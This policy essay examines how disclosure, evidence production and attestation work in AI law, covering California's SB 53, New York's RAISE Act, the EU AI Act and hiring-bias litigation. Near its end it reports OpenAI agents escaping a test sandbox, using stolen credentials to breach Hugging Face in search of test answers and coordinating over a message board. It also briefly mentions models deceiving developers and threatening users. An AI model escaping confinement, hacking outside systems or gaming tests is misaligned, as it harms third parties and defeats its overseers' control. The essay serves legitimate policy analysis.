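# Disclosure, Evidence Production and Attestation in the Oversight of AI: What They Achieve and Where They Fall Short

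## What the three tools are and how each is supposed to work

Disclosure, evidence production and attestation are three legal tools for getting information about an AI system from the organisation that built or uses it. Disclosure requires a company or public agency to give information to the public, to users or to a regulator without waiting for a dispute. Evidence production means handing over records, data, code or access to a system because a court or an investigator demands it. An attestation is a statement by an accountable person, an auditor or a machine that a specified claim is true. Most AI law relies on these tools and seldom prescribes how companies must build their systems.

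### Basic terms

An AI model is the component that turns an input into an output, such as a CV into a score. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) distinguishes the model from the AI system, the larger product that contains it. Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the patterns in those examples. The finished weights determine how the model responds to new inputs.

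Flaws in the examples a model learns from carry over into the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) describes how Amazon gave up an AI recruiting tool after the model reproduced the gender bias in the company's past hiring. To find such flaws, developers and outsiders run tests, also called evaluations, in which they give a system a set of tasks and score the results.

The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer uses it on or for other people. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which US state laws define by the computing power used in training. Two documents from these companies come up often in AI law. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A model report, often called a system card, is released with a particular model and describes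 its tests, risks and safeguards.

### The tools and their alternatives

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish disclosure of information about an institution (a list of all the AI an agency uses), about one system (its training data or test results) and about one prediction (why a lender's software turned down a particular borrower). They call it registration when the information goes to the government and not to the public. Disclosure and registration duties both apply whether or not anybody has complained.

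Evidence production begins with a complaint or a suspicion. In a lawsuit, most of it happens during discovery, when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven things the two sides of an AI case tend to hold unequally: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A judge can order a company to hand over a model, but this does little for a claimant who has no expert to examine it and no computer large enough to run it.

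Attestation was used in product standards before it was applied to AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as issuing a statement that a thing has been shown to meet specified requirements. The *attestation* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats that definition and adds a second meaning, a digital signature over measurements that a computer stores in its hardware. A statement of conformity may come from the seller or from an independent body with no interest in the sale. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation for NIST, calls the seller's own declaration by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products worldwide. The vocabulary of the IEC, an international body that sets electrical standards, notes that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself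 give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

Design rules, unlike these tools, set legal requirements for how a system must work or perform. Licensing requires people to get official permission before they build or sell something, and a ban prohibits it altogether. Licensing of AI already exists in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues. A legislature worried about police use of facial recognition could ban it or require police departments to disclose that they use it.

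The name a statute gives a scheme does not always match how the scheme works. Companies must "register" pesticides in the United States, but officials weigh the costs and benefits of each product before they approve it, so registration works as a licence. Licences also depend on attestation. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) treats licensing as mandatory certification before release. Some commenters to the agency wanted licensing for high-risk general-purpose models, while others feared it would entrench companies already in the market.

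### Five links in a chain

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* pictures accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads on to consequences such as liability and regulation. Merkel approaches the same ground through four questions about any product: how should it perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? Put together, they yield five links that all three tools share:

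1. a claim about the system;
2. the evidence for the claim;
3. the person who vouches for it;
4. the person who checks it; and
5. the consequence if it is false.

Merkel's question about next week applies to the whole chain, because developers update AI products frequently and a claim that was true of the March version may be false by June.

Under each tool, different people make the claim, supply the evidence, vouch for it and check it. Under a disclosure law, the company usually makes the claim, supplies the evidence and vouches for both, which leaves the checking to regulators, researchers, journalists or customers. In a lawsuit, witnesses and experts vouch under oath, opposing lawyers test what they say, and a judge or jury decides. An independent auditor vouches for a conclusion about somebody else's product, and someone must be able to check the auditor. NTIA therefore wants auditors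 to disclose their methods and the criteria by which they qualify as independent, especially while the field lacks agreed technical standards.

"Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). The effect of disclosure depends on who is liable for harm, what other regulation applies and whether customers can act on what they read.

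### One hiring product under four kinds of law

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and advertises that the ranking treats women and men alike. A hospital buys the software. Over a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software puts 200 of the men and 150 of the women in the group that recruiters interview. The selection rates are 20% for men and 15% for women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.75. Under a US guideline known as the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of bias, although Guha and colleagues stress that the rule is only guidance and does not capture all of discrimination law.

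A disclosure law would reach both businesses before anyone complained. It might require the hospital to tell people when they apply that software will rank them. It might also require the company to give the hospital a description of the training data, the product's known limits and its latest test results, and to post the impact ratio on a public website every January. The company obeys the law by posting its ratio of 0.75. A woman who missed out on an interview can now learn that software ranked her and that women do worse overall, but not why she ranked where she did, unless the law also requires reasons for individual decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that rules on automated decisions take effect in both Colorado and California on 1 January 2027.

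If she sues, her lawyers must usually persuade a judge to let the case proceed before they can demand much. They would then ask for her own score, the other applicants' scores, the version of the model that produced them, records of the training data, and the company's internal tests and emails. This material goes to her lawyers and their experts, often under a court order that keeps it from the public, and it may arrive years after the hospital filled the job. It can also be far more detailed than anything on the website. What she can get depends heavily on whom she sues. If the hospital is the only defendant, the software company is an outsider to the case, and Cen and colleagues note that outsiders have stronger protection against demands for access.

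In an audit, a specialist would check the advertised claim before the first sale or at fixed intervals. The company gives the auditor the software, or a set of past applications and scores. The auditor calculates the ratio, compares it with a criterion and signs a conclusion. Customers or the public may see that conclusion and some summary figures, while the underlying records stay private. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software and places the duty on the employers that deploy it. Its final rule specifies impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Where a law accepts the company's own word, the company could sign a declaration instead. Under the international standard that Merkel summarises, the declaration must identify the issuer, the product, the requirements and the person who signs.

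A design rule would require a different product. It might prohibit any ranking with an impact ratio below 0.8, bar the use of an applicant's graduation year, or require a recruiter to read every application that the software places near the bottom. The company's ratio of 0.75 would break the first of those rules, however candid the company had been. A licensing law would prevent the company from selling the software until a regulator approved it, and a ban would prevent any sale.

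Officials enforcing a design rule would still need disclosure, evidence production or attestation to establish that the ratio is 0.75. The rule adds a standard that the product can fail. The lawsuit takes its standard from discrimination law, and the audit takes its standard from whatever criterion the auditor applies. Standards can also backfire. Guha and colleagues observe that companies commonly meet the 80% rule by discarding information that correlates closely with traits such as sex or race, and the discarded information may be the best predictor of job performance.

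### Where the chain breaks

Each tool can fail at every link. The table shows how this might happen to the ranking software.

| Link | Disclosure law | Lawsuit | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company publishes that its ranking is "fair" and gives no measure | The applicant cannot tell which feature ranked her and challenges the wrong one | The audit covers sex, while the software disadvantages older people |
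| Evidence | The hospital never recorded applicants' sex, so nobody can calculate a ratio | The company has deleted the version that ranked her | The company picks the records that the auditor sees |
| Person who vouches | No named person signs the notice | The only expert who knows the software works for the company | The auditor hopes to win other work from the company |
| Person who checks | The regulator files the report unread | The applicant cannot afford an expert | Nobody outside can repeat the auditor's calculation |
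| Consequence | The fine costs less than a repair | A settlement ends the case and the records stay sealed | The company may go on selling after a bad result |

Some of these failures start with the wording of the law. Guha and colleagues think a requirement that software "does not discriminate" leaves room for each auditor to interpret it differently, but a law that prescribes a single measure can miss other kinds of bias. Deciding what evidence to ask for is harder, because the obvious choice may be wrong. If the company published its code and the variables it uses, readers could see whether the software takes sex into account directly. But Yoo argues that they could not see whether it relies on a neutral-looking stand-in for sex, or whether the training data carried a bias into the weights. A developer may also include sex to correct for biased data, so its presence in the code does not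 prove that the software discriminates.

A court is already considering who is responsible for a ranking. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Sellers (2026) reported in June, in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features itself. More than 15,000 people have joined the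 age claim, and the company argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants have difficulty rebutting that from their own knowledge, because a rejected candidate sees only the rejection.

Cen and colleagues find the same difficulty across the cases they examined and call it a "Catch-22" because claimants must justify their request for access with facts that are inside the system they want to examine. Disclosures also need to be checked. To find false or missing statements, a regulator needs its own auditors or whistleblowers inside the company, and both cost money that a disclosure law appears to save.

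How much the missing links matter depends partly on the audience. Guha and colleagues cite two findings from finance. The benefits of mandatory international accounting standards were concentrated in countries that stepped up enforcement at the same time, while hedge-fund disclosure rules brought benefits without regulatory enforcement, among investors sophisticated enough to use the information. Someone applying for a hospital job is probably not in the position of those investors and needs a regulator to read the disclosures. Courts can also impose consequences when they obtain the evidence. In the cases that Cen and colleagues reviewed, orders that forced companies to open up their systems often exposed clear flaws, and settlements followed.

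## Why regulators and courts choose these tools

A legislature that asks a company for information could often have set rules for the product's design instead. The usual argument for the softer choice is that the company knows more about its product than any official does. Other arguments are based on how fast the technology changes, the politics of passing a law, the abilities of courts and the example of financial regulation. Some of these arguments justify only part of what legislatures have enacted.

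### What companies know and officials do not

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's operations at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or working methods, and a performance-based rule sets a result that the firm must achieve. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, which officials or outside auditors may check. The paper treats disclosure as a basic form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm causes.

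The main example is meat inspection. US inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that gave meat and poultry plants much of the work. A plant must chart its process from the food's arrival, find the points at which it can control a hazard and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those points, keeps records and corrects any lapse. The plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its paperwork is in order.

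If officials can measure a harm easily, they can set a performance standard. If firms all work in much the same way and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe the technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest where officials can do neither. Frontier AI fits that description well, since training methods change constantly and nobody can measure the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney. Hiring software fits it badly, since anyone with the hospital's records can work out that the ranking software in the earlier example has an impact ratio of 0.75.

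A company may know more than its regulator and still have no reason to use that knowledge for the public. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms lack the motive to pay for public benefits or to reveal what they know, and they call the gains from flexibility "just potential". A duty to plan can also require very little. Under a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, firms must analyse their use of the chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify a plan to reduce it, but they need not carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

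California's SB 53 is stronger than that. The 2025 law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it but, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), sets no particular standards for what the framework must contain. A meat plant also writes its own plan, but it has to produce safe meat as well, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

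### Acting before the evidence is in

Legislators who regulate AI early may write rules that turn out to be useless. If they wait, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave them no time to respond. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the Assembly committee quotes, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a working group of academics and policy experts, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies publish information about their systems, while outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents provide a check on that information. The report also recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules intended partly to produce evidence about what later rules should say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie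 Endowment report, explains SB 53 in these terms. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management, and public bodies are supposed to verify the results.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains the reasoning behind such rules. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label now, because the label helps produce the missing evidence. A mistake in a process rule can also do less harm. If a government sets the threshold for registering AI models too low, some companies fill in unnecessary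 forms.

Without such rules, companies choose what to publish, so evidence does not accumulate reliably. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

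This is a good argument for disclosure, but a law meant to gather evidence should collect warnings before anyone is hurt, and SB 53 does this only partly. A July 2025 draft would have required companies to report the theft of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a September amendment limited the duty to thefts that result in injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. The theft is therefore a warning of injury that may come much later. SB 53 still covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

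Incident reports may also be slow to reach legislators. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, need not send legislators its first anonymised summary until 2027. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors were already describing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Even once legislators have such evidence, SB 53 does not commit them to act, so they could face the same dilemma again.

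### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a bill that included design rules. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote, covered models that took 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. The table draws on the Assembly committee's comparison of the two bills.

| Matter | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
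|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No ban; large developers describe how they review risks before release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the whole system | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Compulsory | None |
| Redacted records | The Attorney General may request the full text | Developers keep the full text for five years |
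| Changes of scope | A new state board updates the rules | A state department advises the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the SB 1047 penalty could have reached $10 million for a first offence. SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish, report or follow their own frameworks.

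Newsom wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted," with enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he was not rejecting design rules in principle. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that it was not based on empirical evidence. The working group answered the objection about evidence in its report. His objection about size is harder to reconcile with SB 53, which he later signed. That law uses the same computing threshold and imposes its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although the working group had cautioned against generic thresholds based on developer size.

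Lobbying probably accounts for some of the difference. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the bill as "target No. 1" for Silicon Valley's lobbyists. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that two new political funds appeared in 2025, one of them Meta's and the other backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder. Both aimed to discourage AI regulation.

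Amendments then narrowed SB 53. They dropped the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors, including hired auditors and testers, from the whistleblower protections. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, but had to send confidential summaries to the state instead. One amendment broadened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

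Nobody has established who asked for which cut. Wiener's office told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had all taken part in discussions, but said it was "unable to answer" questions about individual edits. Many of the cuts removed ways of checking what companies say. The working group had recommended third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection as key instruments, so the final law reflects the group's trust in companies more than its call to verify their claims.

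There is still a respectable political case for SB 53, because the bill passed and it made enforceable the promises that companies had been free to drop. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as a way to write the industry's voluntary commitments into law and put competitors on an equal footing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. In its letter, it welcomed "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and warned that competition could otherwise tempt developers to weaken their safety programmes. A law can prevent that even if it requires nothing new of companies. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it and many of its rivals already followed most of these practices, so large immediate changes in how they work are unlikely. Several trade groups still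 opposed the bill, complaining that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

### Why courts ask for records

Courts choose the same tools for different reasons. A judge in a civil case decides a dispute between particular parties, on the evidence they bring, and usually after the harm has happened. The judge has no engineering staff and cannot revise the decision every year as the technology changes. Suppose the rejected applicant in the earlier example proved that one feature of the ranking software had harmed her. A court could order the company to remove the feature for every customer, but it would not hear from the other customers and their applicants about what else might change. An order to hand over records, followed by compensation if the records prove her case, depends less on information the court does not have.

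This is a reason for restraint, but courts are able to judge engineering. US juries in product cases regularly decide whether a manufacturer could have used a safer design. They usually award money, and the manufacturer then decides what to repair. Judges have occasionally gone much further and supervised prisons or school systems for years.

Courts that rely on records depend on someone having kept them. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the 1981 appeal over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, as a case in which internal communications about risk helped to defeat the manufacturer. A careful engineer's written warning may thus become the best evidence against the company, which gives companies an advantage in court if they write nothing. Laws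 that require documentation remove part of this advantage, so courts depend on disclosure laws more than their separate procedures suggest.

Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had given courts that power. Such comparisons would suit judges' abilities, because judges could ask whether a company had done less than its peers and would not have to specify how to build a model. The comparisons would not help much if the whole industry were careless.

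### The example of securities law

Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that offer shares to the public to disclose their finances and main risks, and has mostly left investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the disclosures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this system to AI and draws lessons from the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. One practical advantage is that the agency, the filings and the habit of reading them already exist. SB 53 uses language similar to that of securities law when it prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk.

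The analogy to securities law is weaker than it looks, because that law protects people who can refuse to buy. Investors who dislike a disclosure can sell their shares, and managers notice when the price falls. A job applicant has no comparable way to avoid the hospital's software, and someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer. Information that matters to the public may also not matter to investors. A flaw that denies a few hundred people a job interview may be too small to affect a large software company's share price.

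Financial disclosure is also backed by rules and checks that AI disclosure mostly lacks. Accounting standards define what companies must count, independent auditors examine the accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. California removed the audit requirement from SB 53, and the law's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have to publish a framework. Legislators who cite securities law as a precedent for AI disclosure should also adopt comparable standards, audits and liability for false statements.

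### A first step or a substitute

Some supporters of the disclosure laws defend them as a starting point. Ziosi and co-authors call SB 53 a "critical first step", and Woodside told the Public Press that transparency requirements would help to target future regulation. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal draft takes a similar approach. It would require public disclosure and independent verification but not government approval before release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

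Critics doubt that a first step is enough, or that a second will follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for a duty to have reasonable safeguards and for agencies that can set and enforce standards. Critics have grounds for concern, since SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its own framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore obey the law while lowering the standard that the law enforces. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* criticizes state transparency laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework" and proposes independent testing of the products against limits set by a federal body. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for audits and licensing.

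The fear of delay has a historical basis. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to put off regulation. However, they criticise the demand for proof before any law passes, and they favour disclosure duties as the remedy. So far there is little sign that disclosure laws have stopped legislators from going further. Brookings cites Illinois as evidence that compulsory third-party audits, which California gave up in 2025, are fast becoming the standard among states.

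Governments can also go beyond disclosure without passing a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the federal government's framework for frontier models, which officials reportedly finalised in August and did not publish, is "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, an administration that worried about a model found a way to control its release, with less public scrutiny than a licensing statute would have brought.

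### When information should be enough

Meat inspectors can leave the cooking to the plant because they can test the meat. Regulators have much less need to prescribe a design when outsiders can check a company's account against results and penalise bad ones. Hiring software could meet that condition if the law made employers keep the necessary records. But officials who can calculate an impact ratio can also set a limit on it, so companies' superior knowledge does not explain why officials should only require publication. Better reasons are the disagreement over which measure of fairness to enforce and the risk, noted earlier, that companies meet a fixed ratio by discarding useful information. Disclosure and lawsuits may therefore be a sensible compromise, since an applicant who loses an interview can at least receive compensation.

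Catastrophic risks from frontier models meet hardly any of these conditions. Inspectors cannot measure a disaster that has not happened, courts would act after it, and the developer's shareholders would bear only a small part of the loss. Almost the only reason to rely on disclosure here is the need for evidence, which justifies a temporary arrangement. The case would be more convincing if the statutes specified which findings would lead to binding safety requirements and set a date by which legislators had to decide. California's annual reports will give legislators an occasion to consider such requirements but will not require them to decide.

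## Published safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and two events tested it within seven months. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards it had promised. That complaint depends on the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote itself. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked another company. The state office that collects incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

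### What SB 53 requires

The law distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

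Nearly all their duties concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes harms such as a model wrongly turning down a million job applicants.

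| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Annual review; 30 days to publish a material change | The public, with redactions |
| Model report | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services |
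| Incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

The safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The law sets no particular standards for these approaches, as the California Assembly committee noted.

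The model report from a smaller frontier developer contains little more than product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this in the system card they would have published anyway. The duty begins only when a company makes the model available to others, and giving outside testers access does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

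The confidential summaries are supposed to cover that period. Large developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, which must restrict them to staff who need to know. But the law requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use without setting a minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that rules of this kind reward companies for assessing less, or less rigorously.

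Incident reports are short and give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office need not review these reports. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request.

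Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General may sue for the penalty, though victims, competitors and watchdog groups can complain to that office. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the section sets no penalty if they don't, because its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

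### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 was stricter than California's law. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. Her announcement gave maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amended act applies from January 2027.

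The shorter deadline will not lead to reports of more kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois, whose law also requires audits, define a reportable incident in the same way.

The EU AI Act covers more models and imposes some duties regardless of what a company has promised. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it commit, for example, to send a first report within five days of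 a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which California could match only by proving 600 separate violations.

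One document may serve both systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's safety framework under SB 53 and, under the European code, the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework.

### Held to a framework it wrote

SB 53's central requirement is that a company obey its own safety framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. But because a company could be fined for breaking any specific promise, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less or to be vague. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

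The first public dispute about this concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas, including cybersecurity, and attaches precautions to two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework links that level to safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

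The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the system card released with the model had clarified it.

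OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was mixed. The company had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The OpenAI system card reports that the model succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But when Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from errors, the model solved none of them.

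The claim that the text was unclear also has some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and only for large-scale use inside the company. That summary includes no condition about autonomy, so it does not support OpenAI's reading either.

The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, and it has the better argument about procedure. Under SB 53, a company can do this by publishing a revised framework and a justification for the change. A framework restrains very little if the company can instead reinterpret it in the report on the model it is meant to restrain.

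To prosecute OpenAI, the Attorney General would also have to establish which of the company's two overlapping frameworks, the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework, bound it in February. A judge would then have to interpret the disputed clause. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give companies a reason to write their frameworks clearly. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which may protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it has no such exception for failing to comply.

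None of this has reached a court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding or penalty. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made a second allegation in September, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not publish them with its latest models. This allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a document has been published.

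### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The agents' only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories.

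KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

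Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, stopped the attack, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. However, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and Mission Local reports that nobody has established how much the company knew then.

Officials had to decide whether SB 53 required a report. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

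1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

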